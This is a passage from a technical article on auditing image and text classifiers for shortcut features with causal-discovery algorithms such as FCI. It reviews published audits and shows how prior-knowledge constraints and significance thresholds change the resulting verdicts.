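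With real data the approaches can give different results, because skipping a test avoids any error it might have introduced. Bang and Didelez cite earlier work in which tiers made graphs learned from limited samples more accurate, though that work assumed no latent common causes. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues allowed for such causes. In their simulations, a version of FCI that starts from a cluster graph outperformed ordinary FCI. It also outperformed an existing tiered version when latent causes connected the groups, and performed almost as well when they did not.

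The reduction in computation is clearer. Schubert and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 variables and supplied the true relationships for varying shares of the variable pairs. Using this knowledge during the search took fewer tests and less time than adding it afterwards, and the estimates of causal effects were about as accurate. Without prior knowledge, PC took too long to be usable on a realistic network of 107 variables. An audit with a few dozen columns has less to gain in speed.

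Since auditors care mostly about the edges around Ŷ, they might prefer an algorithm that learns only those. Constraints added afterwards can then determine the direction of fewer edges. In an example from Schubert and colleagues, the true graph is X → Y → T and experts know that X → Y. Applying the orientation rules to the whole graph gives Y → T. One of the local methods they extended looks only at the neighbours of T, so it never uses what the experts know about X and leaves the edge between Y and T undirected. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (Zheng, Liu and He, 2024) avoids this problem with a method that uses expert knowledge of direct causes, ancestors and non-ancestors as it explores outwards from one variable.

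These local methods are not yet suitable for audits, however. Zheng and colleagues assume that the table contains every common cause, as do Schubert and colleagues. The audit uses FCI to avoid that assumption.

### The simulation without horizontal bars

Constraints about the features helped in the simulation because some pairs of variables shared no edge. If the auditor also fails to record horizontal bars, only V, R and Ŷ remain in the table.

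All three pairs are now associated, whatever the test holds fixed. Vertical bars influence Ŷ, rectangles and Ŷ share the unrecorded circles, and only the missing column H could separate V from R. FCI therefore deletes no edges, finds no colliders and returns a triangle with a circle at every end. The rule that Ŷ comes last adds two arrowheads:

V o→ Ŷ, R o→ Ŷ, V o–o R.

The verdict on both features is "possible cause", although the network uses vertical bars and ignores rectangles.

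Each of the three edges can be an arrow in either direction or a double-headed arrow, which gives 27 combinations. Eight are impossible. Two of these are cycles, and in the other six, one variable causes another through the third, while a double-headed arrow between the same two means that neither causes the other. The rule that Ŷ comes last is true and excludes nine of the remaining 19 graphs. But swapping V and R throughout the ten that are left gives the same ten graphs, so the rule does not help distinguish the feature the network uses from the one it ignores.

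A theorem by Venkateswaran and Perković covers graphs like this one and implies that every remaining circle is a real ambiguity, which a better algorithm would not resolve. For each of the two edges into Ŷ, some graph that fits the data has → and another has ↔.

More knowledge about the features would not help either. Even if an expert correctly states that vertical bars and rectangles do not influence each other, four graphs remain, one for each combination of → and ↔ on the two edges into Ŷ. The orientation rule that produced V → Ŷ earlier applies only when a test has separated some pair of variables, and no test does so in this table. To narrow the graphs down, the auditor would have to record another feature, such as horizontal bars, or change the images and run the network again.

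### Claims about the world and claims about the model

The only constraints that could settle this triangle concern the edges into Ŷ. An auditor needs to treat these differently from the others.

Ŷ comes last in the causal order by construction. Constraints on links among the features, such as the claim that markers do not determine hospitals, are claims about the world. Experts can be wrong about them, but they have evidence that does not depend on the model. A constraint on a link from a feature to Ŷ is a claim about the model's behaviour, which the audit is meant to discover. Radiologists cannot tell what influences a particular network from their knowledge of what should influence a diagnosis.

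Well-meaning experts can easily assume the answer by using medical knowledge to constrain what affects the network's prediction, Ŷ. An expert might forbid marker → Ŷ because a marker has no bearing on disease, or require effusion → Ŷ because every competent radiologist looks for effusion. With these constraints, the audit would find that the network uses effusion and not markers, whatever the network did.

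In the simulation, the effect of a wrong constraint depends on how the software treats it. Suppose an expert wrongly believes that the network in the table with H, V, R and Ŷ ignores vertical bars. The rule that Ŷ comes last already forbids Ŷ → V. If the expert also forbids V → Ŷ, no arrow can join the two in either direction. The PC programs that Schubert and colleagues examined delete such a link without testing it, and an audit that did the same would report vertical bars as irrelevant. The only remaining edge at Ŷ would be R ↔ Ŷ, so the audit would find no cause of the prediction.

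Yet the evidence for the deleted link is strong. If the network follows the ideal rule, χ² for V and Ŷ is about 1,667 with 5,000 images, far above the 3.84 needed to reject independence. The modified PC algorithm of Schubert and colleagues would look for a separating set, find none and keep the link, so the auditor would see the conflict.

The expert's belief causes a different error if the auditor adds it to the finished graph as the statement that V does not cause Ŷ. V o→ Ŷ then becomes V ↔ Ŷ, and the verdict on vertical bars is "associated through a latent common cause". V now has an arrowhead on its edge with Ŷ and still cannot be a collider, so the orientation rules make its edge with H V → H. This claim about the images is false, since a hidden number influences both kinds of bar, and it follows from the expert's mistake about the network. The software would not report an error, because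 the resulting graph fits every independence in the data.

Other constraints can determine edges into Ŷ without naming any feature. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues describe a stricter definition of tiers, in which a variable in an earlier tier either causes a variable in a later one or shares no edge with it. This rules out latent common causes of variables in different tiers. If an auditor put Ŷ in the last tier under this definition, every feature with an edge to Ŷ would count as a cause, including the rectangles in the simulation. Likewise, an expert who draws a cluster graph with no arrow from "equipment" to "prediction" has assumed, before the first test, that the model uses no feature in the equipment group.

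A claim about the model is acceptable as a constraint if someone can verify it without the audit. The justification has to come from how the model works, not from what a good model would do. For example, if engineers crop the corners off every film before the network receives it, a marker in the corner cannot change the prediction, so forbidding that link is as safe as placing the prediction Ŷ last in the causal order.

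### Why the arrows do not show legitimacy

If experts accepted only the causes of a disease as legitimate features, they would exclude proper evidence, because doctors mostly reason from effects to causes. For example, pneumonia can lead to fluid around the lung, and a radiologist who sees the fluid on an X-ray infers pneumonia from it. Sani and colleagues also regard this fluid, called an effusion, as clinically relevant to pneumonia.

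Fang and colleagues illustrate the same point with a doctor who suspects bronchitis. The doctor will ask whether the patient smokes, which is a cause, and whether the patient is short of breath, which is an effect. Shortness of breath remains informative even when the doctor knows the patient smokes, so a rule that admitted only causes would exclude useful evidence.

Being a cause does not make a feature acceptable either, as DeGrave's example of the patient's age showed.

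The audit's table leaves out the true label Y, so neither effusion → Ŷ nor marker → Ŷ shows how the feature relates to the disease. Confusing Y with the prediction Ŷ can also lead to a bad constraint. An expert may reasonably say that effusion does not cause pneumonia, but a constraint that effusion does not cause the prediction of pneumonia is false for any network that reads the film as a radiologist does.

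### Forcing a network to follow the experts

Constraints on the links into Ŷ are appropriate when the aim is to build a model rather than audit one. *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2022) starts from CASTLE, a network design with one sub-network for each column of a table, including the label. Each sub-network predicts its column from all the others. The strength of the weights between columns gives a causal graph, which experts can inspect and correct. Wherever the corrected graph has no arrow from one column to another, the method sets the corresponding input weights to zero and trains the rest of the network further.

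In one test, Russo and Toni used the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 20,000 training cases, CASTLE had an AUROC of 0.76 and used 210 links between columns. Automatically removing weak links left 46 and raised the AUROC to 0.86. The resulting graph still had income causing sex and age. When Russo and Toni removed such links, 30 remained and the AUROC stayed at 0.86.

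Common-sense constraints without the automatic pruning gave 0.77, so most of the improvement came from the pruning. On Californian house prices, pruning reduced the error for most training set sizes but raised it from 0.66 to 1.02 for the largest.

The method allows the network to predict a label only from its direct causes in the graph. Russo and Toni prefer this because the relationship between a label and its effects may be unstable. A diagnostic network built this way could not use symptoms, since they are effects of the disease. The method also needs a separate input for each feature. Tabular data provides this, but in a network that takes X-ray images, no single input weight corresponds to a feature such as effusion.

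In this setting, experts can decide which features may influence the prediction without circular reasoning, because their decision changes the network itself. If the weights from a column to the prediction are all zero, changing only that column cannot alter the output. A later auditor can check those weights and then safely forbid the link.

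## What have these audits found in real models?

Sani and colleagues audited two image classifiers, one for birds and one for pneumonia, and a Dutch team later adapted their method to text. A group at the University of Jena has examined dozens of classifiers with a simpler method, which tests one feature at a time. The Jena group has reported more shortcuts, but its method can also flag features that a network has no access to.

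### Wing shape in a bird classifier

The bird photographs came from a public collection of 11,788 images of 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Because many species had few images, Sani and colleagues grouped the species into nine classes, such as sparrows, and dropped images from the larger classes to balance them. This left 3,538 images. They trained a ResNet18, the same kind of network as in their simulation, and it classified 86.57% of the 529 test images correctly.

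With 312 columns, many combinations of values would occur rarely or never, so a test that holds several columns fixed would have almost no cases to compare. The team therefore merged the attributes into 26 features. For example, four attributes for the pattern on the bird's back became one feature with five values, including "missing".

To see how much the graph depended on the sample, they ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples drawn with replacement from the original table. They set α to 0.05 and let each test hold at most four features fixed. A feature's stability was the share of runs in which FCI judged it a cause or possible cause of Ŷ. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable. Throat colour was less stable, and most other features had no stable link to the prediction.

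The team also tried LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a single prediction. Both highlighted regions of the bird, but this does not show whether the network used a wing's shape or its pattern. The causal graph can separate the two because each has its own column in the data.

However, every column in the table described the bird, so the audit could not have identified the background as a shortcut. If the network recognised gulls by the water behind them, its predictions would still be associated with wing shape, because wing shape and surroundings both vary with species. The table included neither species nor surroundings, so FCI could report wing shape as a possible cause even if the network ignored it. The stability score counts possible causes together with definite ones, so a high score does not rule this out.

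### Lung findings in a pneumonia classifier

For the second audit, Sani and colleagues used ChestX-ray8, a public collection of 108,948 chest X-rays. They took the 120 images that a radiologist had labelled as pneumonia and randomly drew 120 controls from the images whose reports mentioned no findings. They excluded one image because of missing information, which left 239. The seven features were findings mentioned in the reports: enlarged heart, atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), effusion, infiltration (hazy areas in the lung), mass, nodule and pneumothorax.

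The network reached 74.55% accuracy, but the team had set aside only 50 images for testing, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Over 100 bootstrap samples, atelectasis, infiltration and effusion consistently appeared as causes in some runs and possible causes in others. Sani and colleagues took this as some support for the network, because these conditions are relevant to pneumonia, but they recommended checking the result with medical experts.

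All seven features in this audit were clinical findings, so it could not have exposed a text marker or a scanner setting as a shortcut. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that columns for lighting and scanner settings might be informative. Other methods don't need a list of features. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes an audit that requires no annotated shortcuts. It locates the image regions involved in a shortcut, which people can then compare with what they know about the task.

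The choice of controls is also a problem because no control image has any of the seven findings, so every image with a finding is a pneumonia image. Any network that can tell pneumonia images from control images will therefore give higher scores to images with findings, whatever image features it uses.

Suppose a network responds only to the brightness of the film and classifies 80% of the images in each group correctly. If 40 of the 120 pneumonia images show effusion, the network will output "pneumonia" for 80% of the images with effusion and 44% of those without. χ² is about 17, well above the 3.84 needed to reject independence. For a finding that appears in only five pneumonia images, χ² is about 1.8, so FCI deletes the link. An audit could therefore report the common findings as possible causes and the rare ones as irrelevant, although the network uses none of them.

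### Comparing cases with the same label

The association in this example disappears if the auditor compares only images with the same diagnosis. Among the pneumonia images, the network outputs "pneumonia" for 80% of those with effusion and 80% of those without.

The Jena group's audits test whether a feature Z and the prediction Ŷ are independent once the true label Y is held fixed, as in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021). If the test rejects independence, the group concludes that the classifier uses the feature. *UNMASK* (2026) applies a related check to text classifiers. It takes cases where a cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and tests whether the model still favours the label that usually goes with the cue.

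Testing one feature given the label differs from building a whole graph in several ways:

| | Test given the true label | Causal graph of Z and Ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| **Held fixed** | The true label | Other recorded features, in various combinations |
| **True labels needed for the audit** | Yes | No |
| **Association that arises through the label** | Removed | Remains unless other recorded features account for it |
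| **Association that arises through another recorded feature** | Can remain, and looks like use of the feature | Removed |
| **Association that arises through an unrecorded factor** | Can remain, and looks like use of the feature | Can appear as ↔ |

Holding the label fixed makes sense when the label influences the features, as a disease influences an X-ray, but it can mislead when the features influence the label, because the label is then a collider. In the simulation of bars and circles, the shapes determine the response. Vertical bars are independent of circles, so they are also independent of the output of a network that detects only circles. But among images with a response, circles appear in 67% of those without a vertical bar and 53% of those with one, so the test would wrongly indicate that this network uses vertical bars. The same could happen in text classification, where people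 read a comment and then label it.

### Patches, age and skin colour in skin-lesion classifiers

Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. It scores a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns such as streaks and globules). Reimers and colleagues wanted to know whether successful classifiers use these features or rely on properties such as the patient's age.

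They trained classifiers with the methods of two earlier teams, one of which had won a 2019 competition. Nine of the classifiers detected melanoma, six detected seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), and five networks jointly scored eight kinds of lesion. This gave 23 outputs to test. Software measured most of the features. For example, it measured the border by calculating 4πA/P² from the lesion's area A and perimeter P, which equals 1 for a circle and is smaller for irregular shapes.

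For each feature and output, the team ran three different independence tests with α = 0.01 and counted the feature as used if at least two of them rejected independence. Applying this rule to their test-by-test results gives the following counts:

| Feature | Type | Outputs that appear to use it, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Border | ABCD rule | 15 |
| Asymmetry | ABCD rule | 9 |
| Colour | ABCD rule | 6 |
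| Dermoscopic structures | ABCD rule | 4 |
| Colourful patches beside the lesion | Bias variable | 22 |
| Age | Bias variable | 20 |
| Skin colour | Bias variable | 14 |
| Sex | Bias variable | 4 |

(For dermoscopic structures, the text of the paper gives a total of six.)

All nine melanoma detectors appeared to use asymmetry and border, while none of the six keratosis detectors did. These features were designed for recognising melanoma, so this result is expected, and it suggests that the tests detect real differences between classifiers.

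For dermoscopic structures, a test that detects only linear relationships rejected independence for four outputs, while one that also detects nonlinear relationships rejected it for 20. Reimers and colleagues suggest that lesions with many structures are harder to classify, but that the structures do not favour any particular class.

The colourful patches are the clearest candidate for a shortcut. They come from a study of moles in children. Every image with a patch shows a benign lesion, so a network could learn that a patch means "not melanoma". But images from that study may also share a type of camera or the look of children's skin. Benign images with and without patches could differ in these ways too, so the test cannot show that the network responds to the patches themselves.

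### Features that the network cannot see

To check for false alarms, Reimers and colleagues also tested four features that should not matter, such as the lesion's orientation and the image's number in the archive. They report that the tests flagged a feature as used in only two of the 92 combinations of feature and output, but their individual test results show three.

Both reported cases involve the image number. The network receives only pixels, so changing an image's number in the archive cannot change the network's prediction. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number was probably a proxy for something about the source that the network did respond to. The test correctly detected an association that the label does not explain, but the network does not rely on the image number in the sense used here.

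The same caution applies to a study of cauliflowers. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, tested a network that predicts from drone images whether a plant is ready to harvest. They also tested an adjusted version that reverses predictions judged unreliable from saliency maps, which had raised accuracy from 72.41% to 88.14%. The table covers the features that at least one of these models appeared to use:

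| Feature | Original model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the cauliflower head | Used | Used |
| Average brightness of the image | Used | Used |
| Recording date | Used | Not detected |

Neither model appeared to use the plant's position in the field, its overall diameter or the amount of weeds. A version of the network not trained on cauliflowers used none of the eight features.

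That result is encouraging because farmers judge readiness by the size of the head. But leaves hide the head in the images, so the network must infer its size from something else. Brightness and date are more suspicious because both vary with the weather, and later images contain more ready plants. Penzel and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduced this bias. The adjusted model's scores still rose with the date, though less steeply. With only 194 test images, the test may have missed a weaker dependence.

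A study of faces shows how an experiment can resolve such doubts. In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) tested 17 facial expression classifiers on images of 36 healthy people and 36 patients with paralysis on one side of the face. All the participants imitated a happy expression, so every image had the same label. Classifiers trained on one standard dataset recognised the expression in 97.40% of the healthy people's images but only 58.25% of the patients'. The team tested whether each classifier's output was independent of the presence of paralysis, and whether it was independent of a measure of similarity between the two sides of the face. Of these 34 tests, 33 rejected independence.

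However, the team had recorded the patients with one camera system and the healthy people with another, so tests on these images cannot separate the effect of paralysis from that of the camera. The researchers then generated 200 artificial faces and varied only their symmetry, with the lighting and camera position fixed. All 17 classifiers gave lower average scores to less symmetrical faces. The camera could not explain this effect, although the effect was small for some classifiers.

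### Sex in a brain-scan classifier

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) use a newer method to calculate the share of variation in each network layer's activity that a recorded feature explains, given the label and the other features. They also report how much variation remains unexplained, which can indicate that the list of features is incomplete. Unlike the audits above, this method requires access to the network's internal activity.

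Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given 30 recorded features, ICON identified sex as a shortcut. Some or all of the network's small advantage over guessing may therefore come from recognising sex rather than any effect of alcohol on the brain. A second network estimated people's age from brain scans, and ICON found no substantial shortcut for it among the recorded features.

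ICON assigns any variation that two features share to the one that contributes more. This prevents false alarms about features that are merely correlated with the one the network uses. But if a network uses two closely related features, the weaker one may receive too little weight.

### Emotions in Reddit comments

For images, Sani and colleagues relied on features that people had already annotated, and they found no suitable way to extract features automatically. Automatic extraction is easier for text, because software can count words and sentences. Robeer, Bex and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, used automatically extracted features to audit a classifier of Reddit comments.

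The classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that the team had trained further to label comments as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. It agreed with the human labels on 73.1% of the 5,027 test comments. The audit covered 24 features of these comments in three groups:

- **Task:** 13 features related to emotion, such as the number of words associated with joy, the presence of emojis, and the subreddit (the forum where the comment appeared). Three were average word scores for valence (how positive a word is), arousal (how active) and dominance (how much in control).
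- **Robustness:** six features of form, such as the number of sentences and the reading level.
- **Fairness:** five features related to protected groups, such as male, female and non-binary words, and mentions of a religion.

Robeer and colleagues ran FCI with α = 0.05 on each group separately and on all 24 features together. For Ŷ they used either the four-class prediction or a yes-or-no prediction, such as "positive" against everything else.

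In the combined graph, none of the fairness features had an edge to the four-class prediction. Gendered words and names were linked to the subreddit instead. This is reassuring, but a test can easily miss the effect of a word that occurs in few comments.

### Verdicts that change between graphs

Several emotional features received different verdicts in different graphs:

| Feature | Task features only, "positive" or not | All 24 features, four classes |
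|---|---|---|
| Valence | Cause | Associated through a latent common cause |
| Dominance | Associated through a latent common cause | Cause |
| Joy words | Cause | No edge to Ŷ |
| Emojis | Associated through a latent common cause | No edge to any variable |

The change for dominance could be correct, since dominance might affect whether the model classifies a comment as negative or neutral without affecting whether it classifies it as positive.

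However, the graphs contradict each other on valence. One shows it as a cause of the "positive" output, while the other does not show it as a cause of the four-class prediction. If changing a comment's valence changes how often the model outputs "positive", it must also change the distribution of the four-class prediction, so at least one graph is wrong. The larger graph had more opportunity for error because it required many more tests and because four classes spread the same comments over more cells. An auditor who drew only one of the graphs would have had no sign of the problem.

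The result for the number of sentences looks more consistent. This feature was a direct cause of "neutral" in the graph of robustness features and of the four-class prediction in the combined graph. It is also a plausible shortcut, since it is a poor reason to call a comment neutral.

But the data behind the "neutral" graph support only the verdict "possible cause". In that graph, the edges linking the number of sentences to the number of words, the number of characters and the reading level all have circles at both ends. Because none of these edges has an arrowhead pointing to the number of sentences, FCI cannot rule out a latent common cause, as with the vertical bars in the simulation. For instance, people with strong feelings may write more sentences and also choose words that the model associates with emotion.

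The combined graph includes counts of emotional words, which makes this explanation less likely there, though word lists miss much of the emotion in a text. Splitting or joining sentences without changing the words would test directly whether the predictions change. Robeer and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

### How much of the output the features explain

Before interpreting the graphs, Robeer and colleagues checked how much information the features contain about the model's output by training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the output from the features alone. They measured its success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. For the label "positive", precision is the share of the forest's "positive" answers that match the model's output, and recall is the share of the model's "positive"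 outputs that the forest finds.

With all 24 features, the forest scored 41.95 on the four-class prediction and 59.80 on "positive". Robeer and colleagues regard the latter as a good result for so few features. But F1 depends on how common a label is, so it helps to compare each score with that of a rule that gives the same answer for every comment. The last column follows from how often the model output each label:

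| Label | Share of the model's outputs | F1 of the random forest | F1 of always choosing this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38.4% | 59.80 | 55.5 |
| Neutral | 30.8% | 32.27 | 47.0 |
| Negative | 19.9% | 31.79 | 33.2 |
| Ambiguous | 10.9% | 3.48 | 19.6 |

The forest does only slightly better than this rule for "positive" and worse for the other labels. The features may still be informative, because a random forest does not directly maximise F1 and tends to predict rare labels too seldom. But the scores do not show that the table captures most of what the model responds to.

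If much is unrecorded, many latent common causes are possible, and an arrow from a recorded feature may represent an effect that passes through something unrecorded. For "ambiguous", Robeer and colleagues conclude that they had not found features that explain the model's behaviour.

### Graphs of the outcome instead of the prediction

Some recent methods use causal discovery to explain models but leave the model's predictions out of the graph. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) runs FCI with α = 0.01 on a table of features and outcomes and turns the resulting graph into a set of arguments. Each feature value, such as "female" or "third class", is an argument. When two values are linked, one supports the other if they are positively correlated and attacks it if they are negatively correlated. The software then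 searches for sets of arguments that do not attack one another, can answer attacks from outside the set, and settle as many of the remaining arguments as possible.

The method has to handle columns that determine each other, such as one for "male" and one for "female". In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026), Salgado and colleagues do this by running FCI twice and merging the two graphs. One run leaves out the first category of each feature, and the other leaves out the last.

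The argumentation method produced two sets of arguments from records of 891 passengers on the Titanic. One links death to being male, travelling third class and paying a low fare, and the other links survival to being female, travelling first class and paying more. Both sets also include being under six and a half years old, so age does not help to explain the difference. In data on 768 patients tested for diabetes, high blood glucose had a direct link to the diagnosis.

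The outcome in these graphs is what happened to the passenger or patient, not what a model predicted, so two models trained on the same passengers would get the same explanation even if one of them did not rely on sex. Salgado and colleagues compared their results with a decision tree and with SHAP values and found that all three emphasised similar features. This agreement suggests that the models picked up strong patterns in the data, but the graph still does not describe either model. The researchers present their explanations as plausible hypotheses and have not tested them against a known causal structure. Putting a model's predictions in the outcome column would turn the first step of their method into an audit.

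*Causal SHAP* (2025) explains a model's predictions, but it uses the PC algorithm only to find causal links among the input features. It then uses these links to correct the credit that SHAP gives each feature. Its causal graph therefore doesn't show whether a feature influences Ŷ.

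## How much do the verdicts change with the significance threshold?

The audits of birds, X-rays and Reddit comments all used α = 0.05. That value is a convention from other kinds of research, and there is no reason specific to model auditing to prefer it to 0.01 or 0.10. A different value can add or delete links to the prediction. It can also change the verdict on a feature whose own link remains, because the algorithm uses the deleted links to infer the directions of the others.

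### What α controls

PC and FCI treat a failure to reject independence as proof of independence, so they delete the link and never restore it. In most research, where α guards against false discoveries, a scientist would report the same failure as no finding, and somebody else might look again later. A link survives only if every test the algorithm runs on it rejects independence. If a real link faced ten independent tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting the association, it would survive only 11% of the time. The tests share the same data, so the actual figure is higher, but each further test could still delete the link.

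A smaller α makes every test harder to pass, so more real links disappear. A larger α keeps more of them, along with more false ones. The number of cases matters even more. The table gives the correlation that a feature needs with the prediction for the first test to detect it 80% of the time, if both are yes-or-no variables:

| Audit | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 239 X-rays | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
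| Emotions, 5,027 comments | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The pneumonia audit could therefore easily call a feature irrelevant when its correlation with the prediction was 0.1, at any of these thresholds.

### Why α is not the error rate of the graph

Suppose a table has 24 features, as in the combined Reddit graph, and the model uses none of them and none is associated with its prediction. At α = 0.05, each feature has a 5% chance of passing the first test. On average 1.2 features will pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 71%. If all the columns were unrelated, an average of 15 false links would pass among the 300 pairs of columns. Later tests remove some of these links, but α does not determine how many.

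α also does not limit the number of real links that the algorithm misses, which depends on the sample size and the strength of the associations. α applies to one test of one pair, whereas a verdict such as "cause" or "associated through a latent common cause" depends on several tests of different pairs.

### How one error spreads

Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, trace the effects of single wrong tests. In one example, X weakly influences Y, which weakly influences Z:

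Y = 0.2X + noise, Z = 0.2Y + noise.

The correlation between X and Z is only about 0.04. If the first test fails to detect it, PC deletes the link between X and Z and records an empty separating set. Deleting the link is correct, because X influences Z only through Y. But since Y is not in the separating set, PC marks Y as a collider and draws X → Y ← Z, which reverses the arrow between Y and Z.

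The same mistake can lead an audit to clear a shortcut. Let X be the hospital, Y the style of text marker and Z the prediction Ŷ of a model that relies on the marker. If every test is right and the auditor adds the constraint that marker style does not determine the hospital, FCI returns marker → Ŷ. If the test misses the faint association between hospital and prediction, FCI puts an arrowhead at the marker end of the edge between marker and Ŷ, and the rule that Ŷ comes last puts another at the Ŷ end. The edge becomes marker ↔ Ŷ, so the audit clears the marker.

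Faltenbacher and colleagues report that the test misses the association in most simulations, even with 10,000 cases. Missing it that often would require a much stricter threshold than usual. By the standard formula, a test at α = 0.05 misses a correlation of this size in about 2.5% of samples of 10,000 cases. With 1,000 cases, the test misses the correlation in 76% of samples at α = 0.05 and in 91% at α = 0.01.

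A missed association can also create a false link. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which A influences B, and both influence C and D, which do not influence each other. The direct effects of A on C and D exactly cancel its effects through B, so PC deletes the links A–C and A–D. C and D are independent only when A and B are both held fixed. But when PC tests C and D, it holds fixed only variables still linked to C or D, and A no longer is. PC therefore never tests the pair with both A and B held fixed, and it keeps the false link C–D even with unlimited data.

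With limited data, near-cancellation and a small α would have the same effect, so lowering α to avoid false links can also add false links. FCI would remove the link in this example because A is among the candidates in its extra round of tests.

### The chance of noticing the missing circles

In the simulation of bars, circles and rectangles, the edge R ↔ Ŷ was the auditor's evidence that the table omitted something, in this case the circles. The association behind that edge is weak because the bars offset about half of the circles' effect. Circles alone would give R and Ŷ a correlation of 0.064, and the bars contribute −0.034, which leaves 0.030.

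The first test of R and Ŷ holds nothing fixed, so it has only this remainder to detect. The table shows how often it keeps the link if the network follows the ideal rule. The percentages are an original calculation from the formulas of Sani and colleagues, not results from their paper:

| Images | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11% | 28% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 34% | 58% | 81% |

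At α = 0.05, keeping the link 95% of the time would take about 14,000 images. Raising α to 0.20 reduces that number, but then each test of two unrelated variables has a 20% chance of finding a false association.

The link remains only if the tests that hold bars fixed also detect the association. With 5,000 images and α = 0.05, they nearly always do. With 2,000 images, the test that holds horizontal bars fixed misses it in about 22% of samples.

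If FCI loses the link and makes no other error, it returns

R o–o H o–o V o→ Ŷ.

Vertical bars are still a possible cause. Rectangles are now irrelevant, which is correct as far as reliance goes. But the graph no longer gives any sign of a missing cause, so an auditor would have no reason to look for circles, even though they affect the ideal classifier exactly as much as vertical bars do.

### Measured changes

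The clearest measurements come from studies that use causal discovery for purposes other than auditing. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) ran FCI on the records of patients with spinal cord injuries to choose features for predicting complications and length of stay. Their graphs describe what happened to patients, not what a model predicted. One of the two datasets covers 266 operations for pressure injuries, with up to 87 variables, so it has even fewer cases per variable than the audits above.

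For these operations, the graph had 158 links at α = 0.05 and 205 at α = 0.10. The share of double-headed edges rose from 28.5% (about 45 edges) to 37.1% (about 76). In an audit, a double-headed edge between a feature and the prediction clears the feature, so raising α can clear features as well as flag them.

The researchers also recorded how many features the graph selected for each outcome. They used the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome:

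| Outcome | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay after pressure-injury surgery | 15 | 34 | 79 |
| Length of stay, second dataset (250 patients) | 13 | 21 | 23 |

For osteomyelitis, a bone infection, the graph selected six features at α = 0.05 and six at α = 0.10. Sensitivity to α can thus differ greatly between outcomes in the same data, so a stable result for one outcome is little evidence that the result for another is stable.

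Creatinine, cystatin C and filtration rate all reflect kidney function, yet at α = 0.05 none of them was linked to any other variable. At α = 0.10, all three were linked to one another and to heart failure. Their isolation at 0.05 was almost certainly an error, which Li and colleagues attribute to the limited resolution of their data. They still kept 0.05 as their main threshold because the graph at 0.10 was denser and less stable.

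Strong links are less sensitive to the threshold in larger samples. In *See Me, Believe Me*, Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva (2026) studied testimonial injustice, meaning wording in doctors' notes that undermines what patients say, such as "claims" or "complains". They ran PC and FCI on the records of 41,886 intensive-care patients at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. In the results of both algorithms, race influenced judgmental and stigmatizing words, and gender was the only demographic feature that influenced negative words. Other links and directions changed with the threshold.

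In a further run, the researchers added marital status, religion and insurance, which left 22,624 patients with complete records. They also raised α to 0.15 to miss fewer links. The new graph had a direct link from insurance to testimonial injustice. This direct link cannot be real, because they defined injustice by the counts of four kinds of words, so insurance could affect it only through those counts. But they changed the features, the sample and the threshold together, so the larger α may not have caused the error.

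In one case, the significance threshold α made almost no difference. In *Scalable Causal Discovery with Score Matching*, Montagna, Noceti and colleagues (2023) tested their algorithm DAS on simulated data with known graphs and counted the missing, extra and reversed links. When α rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average number of errors went from 46.6 to 47.6 for sparse graphs of 100 variables, and from 691 to 698 for dense graphs of 200 variables.

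Two differences between DAS and the other methods, PC and FCI, probably explain this. DAS puts the variables in causal order before it tests any link, so a wrong test cannot reverse an arrow elsewhere. It also has a second pruning step, which removes many false links that the first leaves in. But on the dense graphs, DAS found only about a fifth of the real links. It also assumes that there are no latent common causes, which rules it out for most audits.

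### The choice of independence test

α has its stated meaning only if the test suits the data. With continuous data, most software uses Fisher's z test. It calculates the partial correlation r, the correlation that remains after a linear adjustment for the k variables held fixed, and then

z = √(n − k − 3) · ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

where n is the number of cases. At α = 0.05, the test rejects independence if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Holding another variable fixed costs the test only one case, so it can hold many fixed without losing much power. But if the relationships are curved, a linear adjustment leaves some association behind, and the test finds links that do not exist.

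Li and colleagues found that, with 250 cases and α = 0.05, a version of Fisher's z for incomplete data rejected independence in every test on curved relationships where independence was true, even with no values missing. A newer test, based on a pretrained prediction model, was wrong in 80% of tests on linear data. On networks of categorical variables, by contrast, none of the three tests they compared detected more than 30% of the real associations.

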